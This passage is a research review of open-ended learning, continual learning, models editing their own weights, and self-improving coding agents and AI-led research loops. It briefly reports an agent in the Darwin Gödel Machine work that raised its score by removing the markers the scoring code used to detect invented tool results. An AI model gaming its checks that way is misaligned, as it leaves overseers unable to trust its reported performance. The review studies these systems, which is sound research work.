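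AdA, an agent from Google DeepMind, trained in a much larger set of environments. Hughes and colleagues count 25 billion task variants, made by combining different three-dimensional worlds with different games. A program selected the tasks the agent could learn most from. AdA kept acquiring abilities that would surprise a human observer, but its progress began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. Billions of tasks can still lack variety, just as a billion different multiplication problems all test the same skill.

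### Programs that copy themselves

Artificial-life researchers often drop the score and leave only survival and reproduction. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, programs compete for memory and processor time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that Ray started the population with a self-copying program he had written. Parasites then evolved to exploit other programs, and some of their hosts evolved immunity. But Lehman and Stanley report that Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing novelty. In PolyWorld, a simulated ecology where flocking and foraging emerged without anyone programming them, innovation also seemed to slow.

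In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues showed that nobody has to write the first self-copying program. They filled an environment with random programs that could modify themselves and one another, and set no measure of fitness. Self-copying programs tended to arise in several simple programming languages, even without random mutations, and increasingly complex behaviour followed.

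Once such a program exists, it can spread by natural selection, even though no line of code scores the programs. Suppose 1,000 programs are paired at random each round, and one of them always overwrites its partner with a copy of itself. There will be two copies after one round and about four after two. After ten rounds, copies will make up about 64% of the population on average.

It is good evidence that reproduction can start without a designer setting a target. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence, since a program can copy itself without being able to do anything else. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the interpreter, which determines what each instruction does, stays fixed.

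### A population of language models

Random code is a poor starting point for producing anything people find interesting. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes an experiment that started with language models instead. Twenty agents, each controlled by the same version of DeepSeek-R1, live on a 50-by-50 grid. They need food, can reproduce, and die after at most 100 time steps. They can also leave pieces of text, called *artifacts*, for others to read and edit. Because the model's weights are frozen, anything a population learns can persist only in these texts or in messages between agents.

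The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. In the main version, which gave agents only minimal guidance, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average and each agent produced about five artifacts. Agents wrote food maps, rules for sharing energy and, late in one run, orders to report to a command hub, followed by manifestos against obeying them. When the instructions contained only the physical rules, agents wrote fewer than half as many artifacts. When the instructions encouraged creativity, agents wrote almost twice as many but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average.

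A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with earlier ones in the same run. Most scored 0, and in the main version only about 4 in 1,000 scored above 3. Another Claude model traced which artifacts built on others. The longest chain of descent averaged 175 artifacts in the main version and 102 in a version with plentiful food. *TerraLingua* treats the longer chains as a sign of cumulative culture. But the populations with plentiful food lasted only a quarter as long, so long chains had less time to form.

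More seriously, the novelty scores compare an artifact only with what has already appeared in the same run. An early note that said "Hello, I'm alive!" received a 5 because nothing like it had appeared yet. The agents' model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, including many manifestos and rules for sharing, so an artifact can be new to the simulated world without being new to the model or to us. This training may also have supplied some of the agents' aims. *TerraLingua* links their strong tendency to cooperate to the way developers train language models, so leaving a goal out of the instructions doesn't remove the preferences already in the weights.

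The world's physical rules and its list of possible actions were also fixed. An agent could write a plan for a bridge or a trap, but it couldn't build either.

### Devices that acquired a new sense

In all these experiments, people decided in advance what the agents could sense. Two physical devices are exceptions, and they are the most relevant to the complaint about fixed representation.

In the late 1950s the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed electric current through a solution of metal salts. Thin metal threads grew between the electrodes and could dissolve again, and their arrangement affected where the current flowed. Pask rewarded the device with more current when it responded to sound as he wanted. By his account, after about half a day it could tell a tone of about 50 cycles per second from one of about 100, although he had given it no microphone. In his 1993 article *To Evolve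 an Ear*, Peter Cariani argued that the device had made its own sensor. This would be like the gardener's records in the seedling example gaining a temperature column when nobody had supplied a thermometer.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes mainly from Pask's own brief descriptions, which lack the detailed measurements another laboratory would need to check the result.

The second device is better documented because the experimenters, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex, published an account of it in 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. A computer tried different connections between transistors on a real circuit board and kept the arrangements that scored best. One successful circuit used the board's wiring as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, and amplified them instead of generating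 its own signal.

A simple search found a use for radio reception, which nobody had included among the circuit's possible inputs. This counts against the claim by Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman that a machine can't exploit a property its designers didn't list. It fits better with their view of simulations, since a simulated circuit board would have picked up radio waves only if someone had programmed them in. The objective stayed fixed in both devices. Pask decided which responses to reward, and Bird and Layzell's scoring rule always favoured oscillation.

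### Why the novelty runs out

The experiments are hard to compare because each group measured novelty differently. Wang and colleagues counted solved courses, Hughes and colleagues considered a human observer's expectations, and *TerraLingua* used a language model's ratings. A system can also keep producing novelty indefinitely by one measure and still be dull. Lehman and Stanley note that novelty search could send robots to slightly different points in a maze forever without impressing anyone.

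The slowdowns may have happened because the simulated worlds were too small and the runs too short. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that a simulator with a fixed set of adjustable features can offer only the experiences it was designed to produce, however many settings it has. Results from POET support this view, since invention lasted longer in the version with richer terrain. But Wang and colleagues also changed the novelty measure and the transfer rule in that version, so the terrain may not be the only cause. They attribute the slowdown after 30,000 rounds to the extra training that harder courses needed, so computing power matters too.

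The other explanation is that researchers lack a principle for telling a valuable new thing from one that is merely different. *TerraLingua* gives this some support. There are far more possible texts of a few hundred words than any population could write, yet most of the artifacts repeated earlier ones. Enhanced POET's ranking rule partly supplies such a principle, because it ignores differences that don't affect how well the walkers do. But it works only where agents already have scores to rank, so it depends on a fixed reward.

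The limits of its world seem enough to explain why the original POET stopped producing novelty, since its designers had listed every kind of obstacle. This explanation is less convincing in general. When Lehman and Stanley enlarged the maze without changing the search method, the search got worse, though the extra space was empty. A fairer test would give one of these worlds new kinds of obstacles and new things to do, a few at a time, while keeping the search method the same. If limited worlds are the whole problem, the search should keep producing novelty for longer after each addition.

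## Experiments that change a model's weights after training

The language-model agents on the 50-by-50 grid had frozen weights, so they could preserve what they learned only as text. Developers freeze weights partly to avoid catastrophic forgetting, which can be illustrated with a single weight.

### Forgetting, and ways to limit it

Suppose a model has one weight, w. Task A has the loss (w − 1)² and task B has the loss (w − 3)². Training on A sets w to 1. Training on B alone then moves it to 3, where the loss on B is zero but the loss on A is 4. B's loss contains no term for A, so training on B does nothing to keep w near 1.

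One remedy is to penalise moving w away from its old value. With the penalty (w − 1)², training on B minimises (w − 3)² + (w − 1)², which gives w = 2 and a loss of 1 on each task. Tripling the penalty gives w = 1.5, with a loss of 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. Researchers call this trade-off between retaining A and learning B the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

No single weight can satisfy both tasks, but forgetting also happens in models that can fit both. Suppose A needs w₁ = 1, B needs w₁ + w₂ = 3, and training on A has left the weights at (1, 0). Gradient descent on B raises both weights equally and ends at (2, 1), which is wrong for A. If the penalty for changing weights applies only to w₁, the one weight that A uses, training ends at (1, 2) and both tasks have zero loss. Elastic weight consolidation applies this principle by estimating how much each weight matters to earlier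 tasks and penalising changes to the important ones more heavily.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the other classical remedies. Some methods mix old examples into the new training, some alter the gradient steps to interfere less with old tasks, and some give each task its own weights. Erden objected that mixing in old examples becomes impractical as they pile up. Hou and colleagues, however, cite work in which models of up to 10 billion parameters learned new collections of text with almost no loss of performance on the old ones. The training raised the learning rate again and mixed in a small amount of old text.

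However, the survey also reports that forgetting got worse with size in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and that training on one task after another eroded safety training as well as general ability. Some apparent forgetting is recoverable, though, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task. Freezing the lowest layers largely prevents this kind of forgetting. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than training on a fixed set of examples, which may help explain how Cursor can update Composer so often.

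### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 by training networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. They scored a network only on its current task, so forgetting old ones did not lower its score. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves.

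One cause is that units can get stuck outputting zero. Many networks use units that output max(0, x + b), where x is the input and b is a parameter. If one task pushes b to −5 and the inputs in later tasks lie between 0 and 3, the output is always zero, even if b changes slightly. The gradient is therefore also zero, so gradient descent can't adjust b to make the unit active again. Such dead units accumulated in the experiments. The weights also grew larger, and the remaining units became less varied.

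The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, periodically resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. Networks trained this way kept learning new tasks. However, resetting a unit that is idle now could erase something an earlier task needs. It is unclear how much of this carries over to large language models, because the networks in the study were much smaller and went through thousands of abrupt changes of task, while a company might retrain a chatbot a few dozen times before replacing it.

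### Weights that change while a model reads

Test-time training can avoid both problems by restoring the original weights after each task or text. AlphaProof changed its weights to work on one hard theorem. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to ordinary reading with a method called TTT-E2E.

The model reads a text in batches of about 1,000 tokens. It predicts every token in the first batch with its initial weights, W₀. The loss for each token, ℓ, is the same as in pre-training. The program then takes one gradient step on the average loss:

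W₁ = W₀ − η · (average of ∇ℓ over the batch)

The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with W₁, takes another step, and so on. When it writes a long text, it also takes a step after each full batch of tokens it has written.

The one-weight model shows why this might help. If half of all texts are like task A and half like task B, the best frozen weight is 2, with a loss of 1 on every batch. Suppose instead that the model starts at 2 and takes a step with a learning rate of 0.25 after each batch. On a text like task B, the weight goes from 2 to 2.5 to 2.75, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.25 to 0.06.

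TTT-E2E changes only some of the model's weights. A transformer consists of repeated blocks, each with an attention layer and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token separately. TTT-E2E updates one MLP in each block in the last quarter of the model. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pre-training. The attention layers can use only about the last 8,000 tokens, so the model has to store information about earlier text mainly in the updated weights.

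The method also requires pre-training the model differently. Tandon and colleagues look for initial weights, W₀, that predict well when the updates take place, whereas ordinary pre-training finds weights that predict well if they stay fixed. The training program must calculate how a change in W₀ would affect every later step. In a small test without attention layers, updating an ordinarily trained model helped only slightly, but updating a specially trained one made it perform almost as well as a model with full attention.

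The gains over frozen models are modest. For a model with 760 million parameters and texts of 8,000 tokens, updating the weights lowered the loss from 2.825 to 2.805, so the probability given to the correct token was typically about 2% higher. On texts of 128,000 tokens, a version with 3 billion parameters had a lower loss than a transformer that attends to the whole text, and it ran 2.7 times as fast.

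Much of this advantage appeared early in a text, some of it before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a frozen model's weights have to suit everything that might come later, while the starting weights, W₀, have to suit only the next batch. So part of the benefit comes from better starting weights rather than from anything the model learned from the text. Those starting weights are possible only because the model will update them as it reads.

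The method is poor at recalling exact details. When the researchers hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, the full-attention model retrieved it 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6% of the time. TTT-E2E also trained 3.4 times slower than an ordinary transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens.

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, add updates to existing models and leave their attention layers alone. An MLP in these models has three tables of weights, and only the last of them, W, changes. After each chunk of text, the update is

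W ← W + η · V̂ᵀZ

Here Z contains the numbers that enter the table, one row per token, and V̂ contains targets calculated from the tokens that follow. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace. "Ada" produces the numbers (1, 0), and the target for "Lovelace" is (0, 1). With η = 0.5, the update adds 0.5 to the entry of W that connects the first input to the second output. The next time "Ada" appears, the table's output shifts by (0, 0.5), which makes "Lovelace" more likely.

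To test the method, Feng and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the same additional training on about 35 billion tokens. Only one copy could update its weights while reading. On RULER, a set of tests on using information in long texts, the updating model scored 78.7% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 74.3% for the model with fixed weights. At 128,000 tokens the scores were 77.0% and 74.8%. At 4,000 tokens the updating model was slightly behind, at 96.1% against 96.6%. Updating improved the scores of two larger models at every length tested.

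Both methods return to the initial weights for each new document, so the changes don't outlast the text. Feng and colleagues do this to stop the contents of one document leaking into the next. For a user, the effect is much like that of in-context learning. Tandon and colleagues point out that the changing weights can be regarded as the hidden state of a recurrent network, which is the running summary such a network carries from step to step. Whether a model's parameters change while it reads therefore depends partly on which numbers one calls parameters.

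### Changes that last

A company can store a lasting change separately from the model's original weights. In *Microfitting*, Ryan, Devine and colleagues (2026) do this with one LoRA adapter per document. Their company, Interval, designed the system for firms whose staff keep asking questions about the same policies, plans and spreadsheets. A program writes 40 practice questions about each document, and training on them produces an adapter with 12.7 million parameters. The base model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters and stays frozen. When somebody asks about a document, the system loads its adapter and also puts the document in the prompt.

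An adapter lasts until someone replaces or deletes it, and adding a new one can't damage the others. On Interval's own test, the adapters raised accuracy by 38.2% relative to the base model, which would take a model from 50% of questions right to 69%. The system also revises its instructions for writing practice questions based on how well earlier adapters did. The gain was 30.9% with the first version, 37.5% with the second and 38.2% with the third. Each version had a different batch of ten documents, so the last difference in particular may be chance.

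Separate adapters prevent forgetting by avoiding the hard part of continual learning. The system doesn't put what it learns about one contract into a shared model that could use it for the next. Some learning carries over through the revised instructions and joint training within a batch, but the system still has to match each question to its document.

Zhao, Yin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found in *Beyond Update Counts* that changing shared weights permanently is harder. Their evaluation framework, the Control Map, checks separately whether a model learns something new (acquisition), retains it later (retention), and keeps its answers to unrelated questions unchanged (locality). For example, if an edit changes a model's answer for the location of the Eiffel Tower to Rome, that answer should persist after further edits, and its answer for the Louvre should still be Paris. An edited model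 passed on locality if its score on unrelated questions fell by at most 5 percentage points.

All six LoRA settings that Zhao and colleagues selected passed on acquisition, which required only that the new answer become more probable, not that the model give it. None passed on retention or locality, and scores on unrelated questions fell by 31 to 53 points. In one setting, a small model called Pythia learned 81% of the new facts but kept only about 1% of those after all four edits in the sequence. GPT-2 Large failed on retention because it learned only 8% of the facts, though it kept 90% of those.

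ROME, a published method that inserts a fact by changing one table of weights, retained its edits at all 13 combinations of settings tested. None of the 13 passed the locality test, which measures how much an edit harms answers to unrelated questions. At high edit strength, scores on unrelated questions fell by about 35 to 42 points. In a separate test at low strength, the estimated loss was 4.64 points, but the margin of error extended past the allowed limit.

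MEMIT, a related editor, met all the criteria on one collection of facts, losing 2.08 points. AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to directions that should leave other knowledge unchanged, met them throughout a sequence of eight edits. But on a different collection, both MEMIT and ROME lost more than 40 points. The models in these tests had about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and eight edits is very few for a system meant to learn for years.

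The number of updates is also a poor measure of what a system has learned. Zhao and colleagues tested 24 schedules that made the same total number of updates to a model but distributed them differently across its layers. The model's accuracy at finding a hidden item in a text ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all these methods, people or programs they wrote decide how the weights change. In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a model make that decision. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and ran its sessions as follows:

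1. The model answers 256 practice problems in mathematics and receives its graded answers.
2. For up to three hours, it writes Python code that reads and changes a copy of its weights. The software refuses any code that computes gradients or runs a training procedure.
3. It can run the copy up to 20 times, either to inspect the numbers inside the network or to compare edited and unedited weights on the same problems.
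4. The software tests the final edit once on 256 reserved problems, and the model then submits or withdraws it.

In the first eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. It withdrew three times because every edit it tried had failed its own tests, and twice after the test on the reserved problems. The researchers tried the submitted edits on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each. The original model got 57.2% of the answers right. The edit from session 1 raised this by 0.5 points, which could be chance, the edit from session 2 by 4.0 points, and the edit from session 8 by 6.6 points, to 63.8%.

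The best edit added 0.5 to one kind of parameter in 48 layers, which, according to the model's explanation, makes those layers discard older information sooner. Every session started from the original weights, so later gains did not build on earlier ones. The final test also gave the model little help in choosing between edits. It showed a 2.5-point improvement in both session 1 and session 8, although the actual improvement turned out to be almost zero for one edit and 6.6 points for the other.

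Almost all of the gain came from the edited model finishing more of its answers within the token limit. The model had at most 16,384 tokens to reason and answer, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. The original model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers, and the edited one on 26.1%. Among finished answers, 86.1% were right before the edit and 86.3% after it. The extra finished answers may have been to harder problems, which would mean that reasoning improved slightly even though this percentage barely changed, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

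Finishing answers is useful, and the model had correctly identified its failure to do so as its main weakness. But only about a sixth of the original model's unfinished answers were stuck in a loop. Many of the others might have ended correctly with a higher token limit, so the natural comparison is with an unedited model given a higher limit. The edit would still require less compute, since it adds none per answer.

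Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They replaced eight rows in one of the copy's weight tables with very strong random noise, after which the copy solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model, knowing only that some values were wrong, compared the largest weight in each table it examined with that table's median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged table and at most 162 in the others. The model reduced all extreme values in the damaged table and 19 others, and the copy then solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Changing only the damaged table would have given 55.0%, so the changes to the other 19 lowered the score. The repair also raised the copy's score on six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested the repair only on text.

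This is good evidence that the model can diagnose a fault by measurement. But the fault was unusually obvious. Noise less than a third as strong hardly affected the model's accuracy, so it would have left nothing to repair. An undamaged model also did the repair, so the experiment doesn't show that a damaged model can repair itself.

Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. About 90% of the code that the 2B model wrote to edit its own weights didn't run, and the model made no edit. It described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model added random noise to its weights, solved nothing in any of its 17 comparisons, and withdrew its edits only at the end. The 9B model also added noise, but tested the result only on problems it got wrong before the edit, so the test couldn't reveal any harm. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from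 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair task supports this, since only the 27B model succeeded at it. The evidence on self-improvement is more limited. Each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, and the 27B model also withdrew its edit when it had the same token limit. It first made a successful edit in a session with shorter answers, which let it run more tests. That edit raised its score on new problems by 1.1 points.

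### Parameter values, form and objective

These experiments show that parameter values don't have to stay fixed after training. Even the self-editing model counts as fitted, because fitting doesn't require gradient descent.

The model form changes much less. Fan and colleagues required every edited table to keep its shape, and test-time training changes numbers inside a network whose layout is fixed. Microfitting is a partial exception because its total number of parameters grows with the number of documents, as the nearest-neighbour model grows with its measurements. Engineers still chose the size and position of every adapter. Some of the classical methods that Hou and colleagues describe also add new parts to a network for new tasks, following rules that people wrote.

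People set the objective in every case. In TTT-E2E it is next-token loss, and in Microfitting it is correct answers about a document. Fan and colleagues told their model to get better at competition mathematics, and supplied the reference answers and the grading program. The model chose how to change its weights, but the researchers decided what counted as an improvement. An edit could also alter what a model tends to pursue, since training stores those tendencies in the same weights, but the researchers measured only accuracy. They recommend testing every self-edited model for safety and having a person approve it before use.

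## Experiments with programs that rewrite their own code

When Qwen3.5-27B edited its own weights, the software around it stayed the same. Other experiments freeze the weights and let the system rewrite that software, called the harness. People can read, test and undo changes to code more easily than changes to billions of weights. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have rewritten itself only after proving that the change would help. Experimental systems based on it instead try a change and measure the result, so their progress depends heavily on who supplies the score.

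### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single coding agent. It consisted of a frozen language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The agent's prompts, tools and control code are ordinary Python files, so it can edit them like any other program. An archive stores the agents that result. On SWE-bench, a test that consists of repairing real bugs in open-source software, one cycle works as follows:

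1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
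5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

In step 1, an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working offspring gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n)

Suppose the archive contains three agents. The first solves 50% of its tasks and has four working offspring, while the second and third solve 40% and 20% and have none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so their chances of selection are 24%, 65% and 11%. The second agent is the most likely parent, although the first scores higher.

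After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A smaller gain on the full benchmark is to be expected, because which of many agents scores best on 50 tasks depends partly on luck.

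The agents made sensible but ordinary changes to their code. They added the ability to view selected lines of a file, to replace one passage instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
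| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the system gained 19 of its 30 points without needing improved agents to do the editing. Self-editing accounts for the other 11, and the archive mattered more than self-editing. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, much as the route through Lehman and Stanley's maze first led away from the exit. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar scores, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeats of the restricted versions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

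The improved code also worked with other models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19.0% to 59.5%. The code that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, adding only about one point for each of two Claude models.

People supplied the benchmark tests used to score the agents, and the agents couldn't change those tests or the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive. Sakana AI, the company where some of the researchers worked, reported a side experiment that illustrates why this matters. The system was supposed to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never run, but one agent scored well by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect such inventions.

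Several successors change other parts of the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. Suppose one agent solves 45% of its tasks but all its offspring do worse, while another solves 40% and has offspring that solve 50%. The second is the better parent, but a rule based only on an agent's own score would favor the first. Live-SWE-Agent, another successor, rewrites its tools while working on a task instead of between tests.

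Hyperagents, a 2026 system, also makes the procedure for self-modification editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) attributes gains in more than one field to this approach. Hyperagents removes one of the fixed parts that Zhang and colleagues had left for later work, but a new procedure still has to do well on some measure of success.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, rewrites programs other than its own harness. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve takes programs from its database and has language models modify them. It then runs the new versions, scores them and stores the best correct ones. To preserve variety, it can keep several separate populations or the best program of each type, such as the best short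 one and the best long one.

One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results is a method for multiplying two four-by-four tables of complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49, and AlphaEvolve's takes 48. That is only 2% fewer than Strassen's, but the new method also works on tables whose entries are themselves tables. For tables with 1,024 rows and columns, applying it five times takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes further constructions and mentions that other researchers used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how well fast methods can approximate the best answer to certain routing problems.

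Google's Gemini models, which propose AlphaEvolve's changes, require enormous numbers of matrix multiplications to train. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide this work into pieces, which made that part of the training code 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists this kind of code among AlphaEvolve's uses, along with scheduling in data centres.

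A system built on Gemini made the training of later Gemini models slightly cheaper. If ten successive generations each saved 1%, the total saving would be under 10%. That is useful, but not enough to set off rapid self-improvement.

In both cases a program could check the result quickly, by verifying the multiplication or timing the code. Other problems need more preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve's automated search towards valid solutions, so much of the human work went into specifying what a good answer was.

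### Fixed and changing evaluators

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and classified them by what each system improves and who checks the improvement. They distinguish *bounded self-refinement*, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from *open-ended self-improvement*, in which the system also changes the criteria or machinery it uses to improve and has no fixed outside standard. By this definition the Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded, because its benchmark stays the same even though it improves part of its own machinery.

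Nearly all of the papers study bounded loops, most often with an automatic score and a person who audits the outcome. Loops without human review are rare in every category. Many papers (318) are about improving evaluators, but few of the systems rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review.

Chen and colleagues also found that gains are larger when the evaluator is stronger. They rank formal proof checkers highest and a model's unaided judgement of its own work lowest. Repairing code works well because a program either passes a test or fails it. But without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning, and their attempts can make their answers worse.

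This pattern fits AlphaEvolve and the mathematical proofs of 2026. But it comes from comparing many different systems, and an experiment that varied only the evaluator would be stronger evidence. A reliable evaluator also isn't always enough. In one set of experiments the survey describes, a model trained repeatedly on code solved more problems at first and then far fewer, sometimes almost none, even though the reward correctly reflected whether each program worked.

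The survey favours recent and busy lines of research. About three-quarters of the papers appeared in 2026, so few have been out long enough for others to replicate or criticise them. Automatic rules did most of the sorting and one person made corrections. Roughly 54 of the 379 papers added in a second search were only loosely relevant. Chen and colleagues could also see only what companies publish, so the rarity of open-ended loops in the survey is weak evidence of how common they are inside the leading laboratories.

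### Systems that revise their own evaluator

Some published systems do change the evaluator. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described by Chen and colleagues, evolves agents and evaluators together because a fixed test may become less informative as the agents improve. In Escher-Loop, optimiser agents improve both themselves and the agents that do the tasks, against a benchmark that also changes.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University had a model write several answers to each request and score them out of five. Training then made answers like the highest-scoring one more likely and answers like the lowest-scoring one less likely. The model used the same weights to write and to judge, so each round of training also changed how it judged. Over three rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10%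 to 20%, and its agreement with human rankings rose from about 79% to 82%.

The comparison with human rankings matters because a rise in the model's own scores would not have been evidence of improvement. But the answers also became more than twice as long, and another language model judged the comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the gain may reflect length. The scoring instructions, written by people, stayed the same throughout.

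A system that supplies its own score can confirm its own mistakes. Suppose a model is writing a program that adds 20% tax to a price, but misreads this as adding 0.20. For a price of 50, its program returns 50.20. If the model also writes the test, the test may treat 50.20 as correct, so the program passes. CoSPlay, another system in the survey, tries to prevent this by evolving many programs and tests and using each to find errors in the other. This helps when the errors differ, but if most of the programs and tests share a misunderstanding, their agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

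Chen and colleagues describe a similar failure in models that answer questions about images. Training rewarded these models for consistent answers, and they learned to rely on what is usually true and pay too little attention to the picture. For example, a model can be consistent by always calling bananas yellow, even when the banana in the picture is green.

Loss of diversity is another risk. Suppose a model produces two equally good kinds of answer equally often, but its own judge scores the first kind slightly higher. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the first kind by 1.5, that kind will make up 98% of the answers after ten rounds. The judge's average score goes up, although the answers are no better and the model has almost lost an alternative that might be useful later. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's offers some protection, since it keeps agents with lower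 current scores.

These failures show that somebody needs evidence from outside the loop to tell whether a system is improving or only agreeing with itself. For concepts whose worth will become clear only decades later, that evidence may not exist yet, which is another case of the verifier gap. The failures don't rule out a system improving its own evaluator, and the one in Meta's experiment seems to have done so slightly.

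### A laboratory as a loop

An AI company runs a much larger loop, in which its current models write code and run experiments that help produce the next model, which then takes over more of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that whether an AI leads or collaborates depends on who makes the more consequential decisions.

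Anthropic's models rated the work, so Claude was in effect judging how much of it Claude had led. Rating errors seem unlikely to explain all of such a large rise, but the exact figure is less certain. People supervised the work Claude led, so the estimate doesn't mean that a quarter of the company's research ran without them.

Some outside evidence suggests that the loop was speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses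 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that people still set the goals, chose which problems mattered, judged which results to trust and recognised when an approach had reached a dead end. In one project, Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

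Claude was also getting better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked several models for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Selecting moments when the researcher chose badly favoured the models, so the improvement between models is more informative than the comparison with people.

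### Whether the loop is fixed

Suppose every model in such a laboratory has frozen weights while it works, but helps to train a successor with different weights. It may also propose a different network design or a different way of dividing text into tokens, so parameter values, model form and representation can all change from one generation to the next. Bacteria similarly evolve over generations, even though each bacterium's genes barely change during its lifetime. As with Cursor's checkpoints, "fixed" is accurate for one model during one period of use, but it is a poor description of a series of models that help to build one another.

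A critic can reply that people make the series change, as the gardener did by replacing the line with a parabola. This reply was strong when Claude led less than 1% of the work, but it weakens as models make more of the decisions. It also never fully applied to the details. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way of dividing up matrix multiplications that no engineer had chosen.

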